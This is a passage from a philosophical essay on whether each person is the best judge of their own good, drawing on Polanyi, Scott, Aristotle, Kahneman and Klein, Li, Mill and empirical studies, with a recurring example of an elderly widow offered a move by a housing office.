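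About 25 days later, an experimenter reached 40 of them by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they meant to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The control group averaged 0.26 on a standardised index of satisfaction, and the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26.

Wilson and colleagues think that people can easily explain why they like a captioned picture of a cat, but not why they like a Monet. The women's written reasons fit this. They gave about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, although women in the control group didn't much like those posters. Their reasons and later ratings had an average correlation of 0.93. On this account, the women persuaded themselves of a new opinion by giving reasons, and their old opinion returned once the poster was on the wall.

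The evidence for that last step is weak. Only eight women chose a humorous poster after giving reasons, and the researchers reached six of them. Women who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than women in the control group who took one (−0.10 against 0.23). The simple explanation that giving reasons led women to choose the wrong poster doesn't account for this difference. The sample is too small to show whether giving reasons made the posters less enjoyable in some other way.

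Later replications have mostly tested a related but bolder claim, that people choose better after a distraction because they go on thinking unconsciously. In a well-known study of imaginary cars, 60 per cent of distracted participants picked the best car, compared with 25 per cent of those who deliberated. *On making the right choice* reports that other laboratories got mixed results. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people, in which about 60 per cent chose the best option whether or not they deliberated. That result makes it risky to rely on experiments as small as the jam and poster studies, though it doesn't refute them, since they never asked people to think unconsciously.

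If the poster result holds up, it supports a modest version of Polanyi's claim: people can like something for reasons other than the ones they can easily state, and stating the easy ones can mislead them. It doesn't show that nobody could state their real reasons. The drop in satisfaction was concentrated among women who had taken few art courses, which suggests that training helps people describe their liking accurately. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that people who attend to a feeling without explaining it aren't misled about it in this way. So an officer who makes tenants justify a choice before making it may change what they choose, and might do better to ask how each flat feels to them.

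A poster also has few hidden effects, unlike a damp flat, so the owner can mostly tell whether it was a good choice by whether they enjoy looking at it.

### From tacit knowledge to policy

In the journal *Behavioural Public Policy*, Festré and Østbye draw on Polanyi and Hayek to argue against "nudges". A nudge is a change in how officials present a choice that predictably alters what people do without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommend nudges as a remedy for common errors of judgment.

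Part of the paper's argument is that an observer can't see how people manage their own weaknesses. People often have their own methods, such as never keeping biscuits in the house, and may follow them without thinking. Someone who looks badly biased in a laboratory may therefore cope well at home, and an official who corrects for the laboratory bias could make things worse. This is the most persuasive part of the paper, and researchers can test it by studying how people behave at home.

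Festré and Østbye also argue that tacit knowing makes behaviour too indeterminate for nudges to rely on. They draw on Hayek's view that the mind works by classifying. He argued that a classifying system has to be more complex than anything it classifies, so a brain can never completely explain its own workings. Even if he was right, other people may still be able to predict what someone will do. A grocer may know that a customer will buy plums, though neither of them could say what she likes about plums. *Hayek on tacit knowledge* (2010) finds that Hayek often used Polanyi's concept but stopped short of approving its implications.

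Festré and Østbye want governments to educate people rather than nudge them. They take an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who objects to letters that invite women to breast screening at a preset time and promise a 20 per cent cut in deaths from breast cancer. That cut means that deaths over ten years fall from about five in 1,000 women to four. A woman who is given these figures can weigh the benefit against her own dread of the test, which is a good reason to send honest letters. But the missing fact was general and easy to state, and the health service had it, so the example shows how much officials can know that people need to be told.

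### Habit, prejudice or knowledge

A sceptic will say that people often call a feeling intuition when they can't justify it, though it may be habit or prejudice. The clinic's manager might have felt just as sure that the nurse "wouldn't fit in", and might feel the same about every applicant with a foreign accent. Wilson and colleagues themselves say that people would do well to examine feelings of racial prejudice.

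Some people also seem to know their own tastes less well than they suppose. Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly swapped the one they had picked. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question more generally whether hidden mental processes explain people's decisions.

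A defender of tacit knowledge can accept most of this. Jam at a market stall matters little, and a shopper who misses a swap might still notice if her friend moved away. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply to Newell and Shanks that people can think without being able to report their thinking, so a missing explanation doesn't show that no thinking took place. Collins makes the same point about cycling, saying that if he can ride a bike, he knows how to, whether or not he knows how he does it.

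But the cyclist shows that he knows how to ride by staying upright, and a feeling about one's own good needs comparable evidence before it counts as knowledge. The nurse could look back at how things turned out at other workplaces that gave her the same feeling. She could spend a trial week at the clinic, or see whether the feeling goes away when a different manager shows her round. The manager could check how the applicants he doubted got on elsewhere. None of these tests requires either of them to give a reason, and people who do have reasons need the tests too.

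## Mētis and practical wisdom as models of living well

A harbour pilot faces a test of this kind several times a week. The captain of a large ship approaching a major port usually hands it over to a local pilot, and anyone on the quay can see whether it reaches its berth. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott uses pilots to explain mētis, his term for practical skill gained through experience in particular conditions. The widow's knowledge of how to live on her staircase may be the same kind of skill.

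### Scott's account of mētis

Mētis is an ancient Greek word that translators usually render as "cunning", which Scott thinks is too narrow. Odysseus used mētis to trick the Cyclops, but also to repair his ship and hold his crew together. Scott finds the same ability in people who shear sheep, put out oil-well fires or conduct diplomacy. Each of them faces situations that are similar but never identical, so they have to adjust as they go.

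A pilot knows the sandbars, currents, winds and traffic of one harbour, and much of what he knows would be useless in another. But captains and marine insurers agree that inside the harbour his knowledge should prevail over the captain's general knowledge of navigation. Farmers know their fields in a similar way. Textbooks advised against the long-bristled rice that Mende farmers in Sierra Leone planted, probably because it yielded less, but the farmers had noticed that the bristles kept birds from eating the crop.

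Scott contrasts mētis with techne, which people can set out in exact rules and teach from a book. These rules are the same everywhere. For example, a right angle always has ninety degrees. Techne works best where an activity has one measurable goal, such as growing the most bushels per acre at the lowest cost. Scott thinks Soviet collective farming and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers failed largely because powerful officials trusted general rules and ignored what local people knew.

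Mētis is hard to write down for several reasons. Rules don't specify when to apply them. Some instructions make sense only to people who have already made the relevant mistake. Chinese recipes, for example, often tell the cook to heat the oil until it is almost smoking, which helps only those who have let it smoke. And some experts don't know what they are responding to. Scott retells a medical-school story about a doctor who was unusually good at diagnosing early syphilis but couldn't explain how. Two colleagues watched him for several weeks before the three of them realised that he was noticing a slight tremor of the eyes. After that, any doctor could learn the sign from a book. The doctor's knowledge was tacit, but outsiders could still discover it by patient observation.

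Laboratory tests had confirmed his diagnoses. Scott remarks that tests or measurements could verify nearly all the expert judgments he describes, but no laboratory can verify the widow's judgment that she is better off where she is. He also grants that farmers who experiment without proper controls will sometimes draw false conclusions. In *The Aestheticising Vice*, a review of the book, the economist Paul Seabright suspects Scott of a storyteller's bias. Seabright tells a true story about winegrowers who trusted textbook knowledge and became millionaires, and he reports that nobody who hears the beginning expects it to end well. The complaint is fair, because a collection of failed schemes can't show how often local people are right, though it does show that officials can do great harm by assuming that local people know nothing.

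### Whether mētis covers ends

Scott judges mētis by practical success, such as a safe voyage or a good harvest, a test that takes the goal for granted. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus immortality if he will stay on her island. His answer is much like the one the widow gave the housing officer. He admits that his wife can't match Calypso in looks, and says only that he longs to go home. His cunning helps him get there, but it doesn't make home better for him than the island, if home is better.

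Scott does discuss ends when he writes about farming. He accuses agricultural researchers of inventing a farmer who cares only about the highest yield at the lowest cost. Real farmers may want stalks for fodder and thatch, a crop that never fails completely, or good relations with their neighbours. A planner who mistakes the goal will give bad advice even if the soil science is right. Scott goes further and says nobody will doubt a farmer's expertise in his own mind and interests. In a note he adds that the farmer is the best expert on them "whether he is entirely sure of them or not".

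Scott asserts that people know their own ends but doesn't argue for it, and neither does Hayek, who wrote that only individuals know the relative importance of their ends. Scott's examples show that outsiders often get people's ends wrong, but they don't show that people get their own ends right. Practical skill doesn't include knowing which ends to pursue. A pilot, for example, can steer a ship well without knowing which port its owner should send it to. Scott also describes the farm family as an unequal partnership whose members have different purposes, so a husband who speaks for the family's interests may be mistaken about his wife's.

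People sometimes learn about their goals while pursuing the means, rather than choosing a goal first. Scott cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that policy-makers can never neatly separate ends from means. Similarly, somebody who starts cooking for friends on Fridays to save money may discover that the evenings matter more to her than the money.

### Aristotle on practical wisdom

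Aristotle was more explicit about ends. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes practical wisdom, or phronesis, as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for oneself, meaning what makes a whole life good and not only a part of it, such as health or strength. Practical wisdom differs from a craft because acting well is itself the aim of action, whereas a potter works to produce a pot, which is separate from the making of it.

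Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Aristotle says that someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. He thinks the young can be excellent geometers but not practically wise because people learn particulars by experience. He advises paying attention to what older and experienced people say even when they offer no proof, because experience has given them an eye for what is right.

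Aristotle also says that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom finds what leads to it. In the 1970s the philosopher David Wiggins argued that finding "what leads to it" includes working out what the goal consists of, so practical wisdom doesn't concern only means, as Aristotle's wording might suggest. The widow already wants to live well. She has to settle whether living well, at 81 and with her hip, consists more in warmth or in company, and she can't do that by finding a more efficient way to reach a fixed goal.

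Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from what translators call cleverness, the ability to achieve any goal, good or bad. Scott's mētis is closer to cleverness, since a swindler could have plenty of it.

Aristotle thought few people had practical wisdom, which counts against citing him to show that each person knows their own good. Practical wisdom, in his account, requires good character as well as long experience. He names the statesman Pericles as someone who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. So although practical wisdom depends on particulars, the wisest judge of a person's circumstances may be someone else. On Aristotle's view, a sensible neighbour who has known the widow for thirty years could be right about the flat when the widow is wrong.

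### Wisdom as a skill

Some modern philosophers think the gap between wisdom and skill is smaller than Aristotle supposed. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares virtue, including the practical wisdom it requires, with playing the piano. A beginner copies her teacher, but to become good she has to understand what she is doing and keep trying to do it better. Annas contrasts this with the routine of a commuter who drives the same route every day. She also expects people with a skill to be able to explain what they do and why, so her account gives less support than Scott's to the idea that wisdom is tacit.

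Jason Swartwood argues in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2013) that a wise person decides how to live, all things considered, with the same kind of ability that an experienced fire commander uses. Commanders often see at once what to do, but they also deliberate and notice when they have misread a situation. On this view, the widow's unexplained "no" could be an expert's quick recognition, but her expertise would also include noticing that she has never faced a choice like this one.

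One objection to treating wisdom as a skill comes from Aristotle. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose may still be an excellent potter, but someone who knowingly spoils her life isn't wise. Defenders of the skill model can reply that the potter has the skill but doesn't care to use it, and that wisdom is a skill together with the will to use it. That seems a reasonable answer, though in giving it they concede that wisdom is more than skill.

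Critics also say that skilled people deliberate only about means, while a wise person has to think about ends. Cheng-hung Tsai answers in *Phronesis and Techne* (2020) that people with ordinary skills have to deliberate about ends too. A doctor treating a dying man, for example, has to decide whether helping him means giving him another month or a comfortable week. Tsai's reply reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. The doctor's profession rules out most of the goals she might pursue and gives her colleagues some standard for judging her work. No profession does that for a person deciding whether to give more of her life to work or to friends.

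### Regular surroundings and prompt feedback

Much of the research on fire commanders that Swartwood draws on comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who admired expert intuition. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for studying errors of judgment, distrusted it. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they agreed on most points. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to help predict what will happen, and the person has had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. How confident the person feels is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

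The surroundings can be regular even when individual cases are unpredictable. A poker player can't know the next card, but good players learn which hands to bet on. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose record of sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid looked as good as that of the doctor who spotted syphilis. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease.

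Experience alone teaches less readily even in the case of Scott's pilots. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman points out that a driver quickly learns to take bends because the car responds at once, whereas pilots find it much harder to learn from experience alone because a large ship responds so slowly. The effects of people's choices on their lives often take even longer to appear.

Daily routine meets both conditions fairly well. The widow has had nearly thirty thousand mornings, and she usually finds out by ten o'clock whether she has overstrained her hip. She is probably the best authority on how to get through an ordinary day. But she can't learn about slow harms this way, such as the effect of damp on her lungs.

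Friends also give a lot of feedback, often within seconds, and someone who has known a friend for twenty years can tell from one word on the telephone that something is wrong. This knowledge is local, like knowledge of one harbour, and may be of little use with a new acquaintance. The feedback is also less clear than it looks, because people are polite and those who drift away seldom explain why. Some of it, like the typhoid doctor's, is produced by the person's own behaviour and seems to confirm what he already believed. For example, a man who expects his friends to drop him may become so guarded that they do.

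Work provides both conditions for some judgments but not for others. Kahneman and Klein observe that the same professional may have real expertise in some tasks and none in others. A nurse learns within one shift whether she can calm a frightened patient. It is harder for her to learn whether she should have become a nurse, because she chose her profession once, at nineteen, and may have doubts only at forty, after both she and the hospitals have changed.

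Marriage has the same division. Husbands and wives get daily practice in living with each other, and many become very good at it, but they get no such practice in choosing whom to marry. Someone who has been on a hundred first dates has had plenty of feedback about first dates, but the qualities that make a person good company for an evening may have little to do with kindness during a long illness. People who marry several times get more evidence, though it comes years apart and concerns different partners.

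Parents get plenty of practice at looking after the child they have, though a second child may not respond to what worked with the first. But people decide to have a first child before they have any of this practice, and they can't reverse the decision. Someone could look after a sister's baby for a month and learn about broken nights, but not what it is like to be unable to hand the baby back.

Living is therefore most like a craft when people carry on with a life they already have, and least like one when they have to choose between lives. Annas draws a related distinction between the circumstances of a life and the living of it, and compares the circumstances to the materials a craftsman works with. The widow may be an expert at living on her staircase, which gives her good knowledge of what she would lose by moving. She knows much less about what she would gain, because she lacks the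 same local knowledge of life across town.

People can sometimes turn one big choice into several small ones. Scott advises planners to take small steps and prefer changes they can undo. He describes a forest engineer in Japan who built one or two small dams in an eroding valley, waited to see how the water responded, and then chose the next site. Similarly, a couple can rent in a new town before selling their house, though some choices, such as having a child, can't be divided this way.

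When people can't practise a choice themselves, they can still learn from others who have already made it. An officer who has moved 400 tenants has seen far more moves than any of them, but he has the necessary experience only if he goes back to see how they are getting on. If he sees them only on the day they collect their keys, he quickly learns how they feel that day and almost nothing about how they feel the following winter. His belief that they benefited from moving may then be no more expert than the widow's belief that she wouldn't. She could learn from good follow-up how likely tenants are to benefit. Scott notes that an insurer can rely on odds because it covers many voyages, whereas a captain cares about one. The widow is in the captain's position. If she knows that something true of her made other tenants unhappy after they moved, she has a reason not to rely on the average.

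### Local knowledge and earlier schemes

Scott's account suggests that local people develop their own knowledge and that the state then arrives and ignores it. In *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes*, the anthropologist Tania Murray Li (2005) questions the picture of an all-seeing state spreading from the centre into places beyond its reach. She adds that scientists, social reformers and charities also try to govern how people live.

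Her book *The Will to Improve* (2007) follows such attempts in Indonesia, where she finds that improvement programmes have shaped landscapes, livelihoods and identities for almost two centuries. One area in the highlands of Central Sulawesi has been through many of them. Officials moved highlanders into the valleys to give them roads and services, but the valleys didn't have enough land, and many of those who moved ended up with none. Some of what these villagers know about getting by is therefore knowledge of conditions that earlier officials created.

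Outside influences shape their aims too. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, Li writes that governments work partly by "educating desires", often without people noticing. Campaigners can have a similar effect. Freddy, a young man from Lake Lindu, came home from Java when officials were planning a dam that would flood his village's land. The headman sent him to keep an eye on an organisation that was helping villagers oppose the dam, and he came to agree with what he heard. He began to see himself as a member of an indigenous people defending its territory, which he hadn't when he left to study. In *Governmentality* (2007), Li writes that no person or place is a blank slate and that people who resist a scheme don't do so from a position outside power.

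Other anthropologists have reached similar conclusions. Dove (2006) reports that many anthropologists have given up the idea of a separate "indigenous knowledge" and write instead about hybrids that modern life has produced. Herzfeld (2005), in *Political optics and the occlusion of intimate knowledge*, says that Scott underestimates how often officials collude with local people and alter schemes as a result. Officials can have local knowledge too, as does a housing officer who has bent the rules for tenants for twenty years.

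Scott could accept much of this. He avoids the phrase "traditional knowledge" because mētis constantly changes, and he mentions West African farmers who already had myths about a maize goddess although they had probably grown maize, a crop from the Americas, for no more than two generations. He also says that rigid schemes can make people passive, and so help produce the dependent population that the planners had assumed.

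The history makes little difference to knowledge of means. Suppose the people on the widow's street only began checking on neighbours whose curtains stayed drawn after the housing office stopped sending a warden round. The office's policy would then have produced the custom, but the neighbours would still know how to tell when someone is in trouble, and the office wouldn't. Li herself finds that some of the sharpest criticism of improvement schemes comes from people who have lived through them.

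The history matters more for ends. A want isn't mistaken just because somebody else encouraged it, since other people influence what everyone wants, and Freddy may have understood his situation better after listening to the campaigners. Planners also can't assume that local people want them to stay away. Li (2001), in *Relational Histories and the Production of Difference on Sulawesi's Upland Frontier*, found that hill people were often eager for the benefits they expected from closer ties with the state. But if a scheme has taught people what to want, their satisfaction with it is weaker evidence that it is good for them. Suppose the office has told its tenants for thirty years that sensible older people live in small flats near a lift. If most of them now say in a survey that they want this, their answers may mainly reflect what the office told them.

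## Mill's argument that each person is the best judge of their own interests

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues against paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. His argument relies on comparing how well the person and those who would interfere can judge that good. For example, tenants who have taken their idea of a good old age from the housing office may be poor judges of their own good, but the office could be a worse one. Mill allows society to use the law or the pressure of opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others, though people may still advise, plead with or warn the person.

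### The argument from knowledge

Mill gives his reasons about knowledge in chapter 4, where the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person cares more about their own well-being than anyone else does, except perhaps someone strongly attached to them.
2. Even the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has.
3. A society that overrules someone for their own good has to rely on "general presumptions". These may be false, and officials may misapply them even when they are true.
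4. So society is more likely than the person to be mistaken, and should leave the decision to the person.

Mill says that people have the "means of knowledge" about their own "feelings and circumstances", which is a weaker claim than that they know what is good for them. Someone who owns a dictionary has the means of knowing what a word means but may still misuse it. "Feelings and circumstances" also cover only part of what affects a person's life. They include a widow's loneliness on a Sunday but not the slow effect of damp on her lungs.

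Mill is arguing against interference by people who look at a life "merely from without". The widow's daughter rings her every evening, so she isn't one of them, and she may care about her mother's life almost as much as her mother does. Mill's argument is therefore much stronger against a ministry making decisions for the widow than against her daughter doing so.

Later in the chapter Mill gives what he calls the strongest argument against public interference with private conduct: when the public does interfere, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He thinks majorities act on their own dislikes and seldom ask what is good for the person. He imagines a mostly Muslim country that forbids everyone to eat pork because the majority finds it disgusting. This argument would hold even if people were poor judges of their own interests. It also applies to officials with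 interests of their own. If housing officials want the widow's flat for a family, they have a motive for believing that a move would do her good.

### Where Mill makes exceptions

Mill applies his principle only to adults "in the maturity of their faculties". He excludes children and what he calls "backward states of society", where he accepts despotism if it improves the people it rules. He worked for the East India Company for most of his career, and the British officials who governed India also judged whether Indians were ready to govern themselves. Those who decide who counts as competent keep much of the power to overrule people's judgment of their own interests, which Mill's argument was supposed to take away.

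A competent adult may also lack a fact. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill says an officer may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill also makes exceptions for someone who is delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. By the same reasoning, a government may make chemists label poisons, because no buyer could wish not to know that a product is poisonous. The housing officer can tell the widow what cold does to people of 81, and leave her to judge whether her friend's company is worth the risk.

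Mill had already set out more exceptions in *Principles of Political Economy* (first published in 1848). He accepts, for most of life, the popular saying that people understand their own business better than the government does and care about it more. He thinks workers are generally the best judges of how to do their work, but that buyers are not always good judges of the product. They usually are when buying food or clothes, but often not when choosing education, because the people who most need it tend to want it least. "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation," he writes. He wants the state to provide schools and require parents to have their children taught, but not to have a monopoly on teaching.

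Mill also denies that people are reliable judges when they bind themselves for life. He says the presumption in favour of a person's judgment holds only when that judgment rests on actual, and especially present, experience. Someone who stays in an arrangement she could leave gives some evidence that it suits her, but almost none if she is there because she signed an unbreakable contract at twenty. Mill's main example is marriage. In *On Liberty* he gives a similar reason for refusing to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery.

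By this test, the widow's decision to stay deserves more trust than a decision to give up her flat for good, especially if the office keeps its offer open so she can change her mind next winter. But people also stay where they are out of inertia, so her staying is weaker evidence than Mill's reasoning suggests.

Mill also makes an exception for business that people can't manage in person. Shareholders have to leave a company to its directors, and he sees little reason to expect directors to take more care than public officials would.

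Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, thinks the exceptions go so far that they conflict with the principle. He says Mill would let the state interfere in schooling, marriage, childbearing and divorce, and calls this "elastic paternalism". Part of this charge fails, because making a father send his daughter to school protects the daughter, and Mill always allowed the state to protect other people. The refusal to enforce lifelong contracts is harder to explain as protecting others.

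### Two readings, and the competent judges

The philosopher Jonathan Riley thinks Mill's argument is consistent and sound. On his reading, a competent adult is the best judge of her own good as she conceives it, even though she isn't always prudent. Other people may need to give her readily available public information about external things, which for Riley include bridges and her own body. Once she has the information, nobody should stop her from doing what she thinks her good requires. Riley also holds that a state doesn't coerce anyone by declining to enforce a lifelong contract.

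Riley's version is easier to defend than the popular saying because it claims less. On this version, the officer can be the better judge of the facts about damp, while the widow is the best judge of what she wants from her remaining years. But this makes her the best judge only of her good "as she conceives it". If an objective-list theory of well-being is true, that conception can be mistaken, and she may not be the best judge of what is good for her.

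Piers Norris Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, attributes a stronger claim to Mill to explain why his ban on paternalism is absolute. Mill valued individuality and thought people develop by making their own choices, but Turner argues that these benefits could justify only a presumption against interference, which a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh. He concludes that the absolute ban depends on a claim about competence. On this reading, before the facts of a case are known, a rational adult is always more likely than anyone else to decide well about her own good, so it would never make sense to let someone else decide for her.

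He supports this reading with two parallels. Mill wanted towns to control purely local business because central government lacks detailed knowledge of local people and things, even though it may know more about governing in general. He also thought one civilised country should not interfere in the internal affairs of another because it had no chance of understanding them. Turner adds that Mill defended extra votes for educated people by the same reasoning, since he wanted to give each decision to whoever was most competent to make it.

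If Turner is right, the argument protects the widow only while she is the better judge of her own good. If someone else became the better judge, the same reasoning would support letting that person decide. Turner accepts something close to this. He thinks Mill could have dropped the absolute ban in light of modern psychology and behavioural economics and kept his other arguments for liberty.

Mill's account of pleasure also seems to allow that some people judge pleasures better than others. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all who have experienced both would choose. A man who has only played pushpin can't judge whether poetry is better. So Mill has people rely on experienced judges to learn which pleasures are worth most, although in *On Liberty* he calls the ordinary person "the final judge" of his own concerns.

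Mill's view that each person best judges their own interests is compatible with his appeal to experienced judges if the two answer different questions. Experienced judges compare kinds of pleasure in general, while a man knows whether he is too tired to read tonight. They may also advise him without having any right to force him. And the public that Mill feared was a prejudiced majority, not a group of experienced judges. But this defence concedes that people can be wrong about what makes up their own well-being. In Mill's sense, a tenant who has lived both on a friendly but cold staircase and in a warm but anonymous block would be a more competent judge of how the two compare than the widow.

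### When one option for everyone beats free choice

Mill says that general presumptions are as likely as not to fail in individual cases. Arithmetic partly determines how often they must fail before people do better by choosing for themselves.

Suppose the housing office is deciding whether to move 1,000 older tenants. Each would be better off either moving or staying, and everyone who ends up in the wrong home loses the same amount. Let *q* be the share of tenants who would be better off with the option the office chooses, and *a* the share who would choose rightly for themselves. Imposing the office's option puts 1,000 × *q* tenants in the right home and free choice puts 1,000 × *a* there, so imposing it is better only if *q* is greater than *a*.

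Suppose moving suits 70 per cent of 1,000 tenants (*q* = 0.70) and 65 per cent would choose correctly (*a* = 0.65). A compulsory move then puts 700 tenants in the right home, compared with 650 under free choice. The office does better even though it knows nothing about any particular tenant and most tenants judge well. If mistakes are equally common among those who should move and those who should stay, the office prevents 245 tenants from wrongly staying but also forces out 195 who would rightly have stayed.

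Now suppose there are five kinds of home, and the one that suits the most people suits only 35 per cent (*q* = 0.35). Choosing among five is harder, so only half the tenants choose correctly (*a* = 0.50). Imposing the most widely suitable option puts 350 people in the right home, while free choice puts 500 in the right home. Free choice now does much better, even though these tenants are worse judges than before, because no single option suits many of them. The case for letting people choose therefore depends as much on how much they differ as on how well they know themselves.

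The comparison so far assumes that the office knows which option suits most people. In the first example, if it wrongly made everyone stay, only 300 tenants would be in the right home. The office can expect a better result than free choice only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure that moving suits the 700. This gives some support to Mill's remark that presumptions may be "altogether wrong".

The stakes are rarely equal either. If being wrongly moved is over about 25% more harmful than wrongly staying, the harm to the 195 outweighs the benefit to the 245. This could easily be true for people who would lose the friends they see every day. The model also gives the office only one crude policy. The office could instead raise *a* with better information or a two-week trial, or compel only tenants whose flats are dangerous. The model also treats each decision as a single event, though people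 who choose badly can learn from it, as can their neighbours.

Choosing may also be worth something in itself. If deciding for herself is worth a tenth as much to each tenant as being in the right home, free choice in the first example scores higher, at 0.75 against 0.70. Mill thought the business of life was part of a people's practical education, because it exercises their judgment and self-control. But some people would pay to avoid a decision, and for them having to choose lowers the score.

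### How well outsiders know a person's tastes

Christmas presents offer a small test of how well outsiders choose for someone. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), the economist Joel Waldfogel surveyed two groups of Yale students about the presents they had received. The 86 students in the first group estimated that givers had spent an average of $438 on them, but said they would have paid only $313 for the same things, leaving aside sentimental value. The 58 students in the second group said how much cash would have pleased them as much as each gift. This method gives higher values, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the students still valued gifts other than cash at 84 per cent of their price on average.

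The students valued presents from grandparents at 63 per cent of their price and presents from aunts and uncles at 64 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent for parents and siblings and 99 per cent for friends. Grandparents presumably cared about these students a great deal, so the difference suggests that you can care about someone without knowing what she would like. Many grandparents seem to have realised this, since 42 per cent of their gifts were cash or gift certificates. But the survey covered only 15 other gifts from grandparents and 31 from friends, and the values of the friends' gifts varied enormously.

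Waldfogel allows that a giver can sometimes do better than cash by choosing something the recipient would have liked but didn't know about. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1996) ran a similar survey and found that recipients on average valued gifts above their price. John List and Jason Shogren (1998) also found that gifts were worth more than their price when they used an auction with real money and counted sentimental value. It is reasonable to leave out sentimental value when measuring how well givers know a person's tastes, but not when measuring whether presents do people good. According to the American Economic Association, Waldfogel later recommended gift cards as a compromise.

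These gift studies measured success by the recipient's own valuation, so they could not have shown that recipients misjudge their own good. A grandmother's gift of a smoke alarm, for example, may benefit her grandson more than the price he would pay for it suggests. The studies therefore support Mill's claim that outsiders know less about a person's tastes, but they do not test the assumption that tastes are a good guide to well-being.

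Experiments that compare cash with goods in kind can avoid this problem by measuring health. In *Testing Paternalism*, Jesse Cunha (2014) studied a Mexican programme that gave some randomly chosen villages boxes of food and others cash. He found few differences in what the children ate, and none in their height, weight, sickness or rates of anaemia. One reason may be that the boxes held less food than families would have bought anyway, which freed money for other things. In northern Ecuador, Melissa Hidrobo and colleagues (2014) compared cash, food and vouchers. All three improved people's diets, but food increased calories the most and vouchers increased variety the most. So which of the three did people the most good depends partly on what a planner decides to count.

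These results are evidence against officials who assume that poor families will waste money. They are weaker evidence that each person is the best judge of their own interests, since parents were choosing for their children, and food is something people buy every week. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, doubted that buyers would remain better judges than governments as inventions made the things they used more complicated. A mother can probably choose beans better than a ministry can, but she may not be able to tell whether a boiler is safe.

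### Whether the same things satisfy everyone

If people differ little in what is good for them, *q* will be high and a planner can do well with one rule. Emorie Beck and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in *Towards a personalised happiness approach to capturing change in satisfaction*, using surveys that followed 40,074 people in Germany, Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Australia for up to 33 years. They compared each person's overall life satisfaction over time with that person's satisfaction with health, income, housing, work and relationships.

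For some people, satisfaction with these areas seemed to influence overall satisfaction, and for others the influence seemed to go the other way. Between 41.4 and 50.8 per cent showed mainly one of these two patterns, 19.3 to 25.9 per cent showed influence in both directions, and the rest showed no clear connection. *The Secret to Happiness Lies Within You, Or Society — Or Both*, an account of the study from Beck's university, UC Davis, reports her view that the most effective policies would be tailored to the individual. Improving housing, for example, might do little for someone whose overall satisfaction doesn't depend on it.

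That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Thirty yearly answers are a small sample for estimating how several parts of one person's life affect each other, and chance alone would make identical people look different. Beck and colleagues say that individual patterns are hard to distinguish from random error. Analyses of whole populations give a simpler picture. Prati (2025), in *The Relationship Between Global and Domain‐Specific Evaluations of Life Satisfaction*, studied 25,181 people in Switzerland and found that satisfaction with each of five areas predicted later life satisfaction, and that life satisfaction predicted later satisfaction with each area. Both findings could be true, since a population average can include people who show only one of these patterns or neither.

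Rohrer and Schmukle (2018), in *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity*, used a survey that asked 5,049 Americans directly how important ten areas of life were to them and how satisfied they were with each. If people differ in what matters to them and can say how, then giving more weight to the areas each person calls important should predict that person's life satisfaction better. It didn't, though giving everyone the same set of weights, with family counting for more than housing, helped slightly.

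One explanation is that people differ less than Mill thought. Another is that the ratings were too alike to be useful, since 72 per cent of respondents called their family life extremely important and most of the others called it very important. Or people may weigh the parts of their lives differently but be unable to report the weights on a five-point scale, as someone who believes in tacit knowledge would expect. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that people differ in ways they can easily state.

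These are also studies of the causes of satisfaction. Two people might both need friendship to live well, but one might find it at church and the other at a betting shop. The value of *q* also depends on the decision. Almost everyone is better off without lead in the water, but no single street would suit most tenants.

### Hart, Conly and Hanna

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Mill trusted individual judgment too much. He wrote that people often choose without reflection, in pursuit of a passing desire, in distress that clouds their judgment, or under pressure from others that is too subtle to prove in court. He thought Mill had given the ordinary person the psychology of "a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed" and who knows what makes him happy.

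A defender of Mill can accept much of this, since Mill already lets an officer hold back someone too agitated to think. If the widow was grieving when she refused the flat, the office could ask again in six months. But everyone is sometimes tired, sad or under pressure, so an official could use this exception to overrule almost anybody. Hart's examples also show only that *a* is lower than Mill supposed, not that officials, who have passing enthusiasms and pressures of their own, would judge better.

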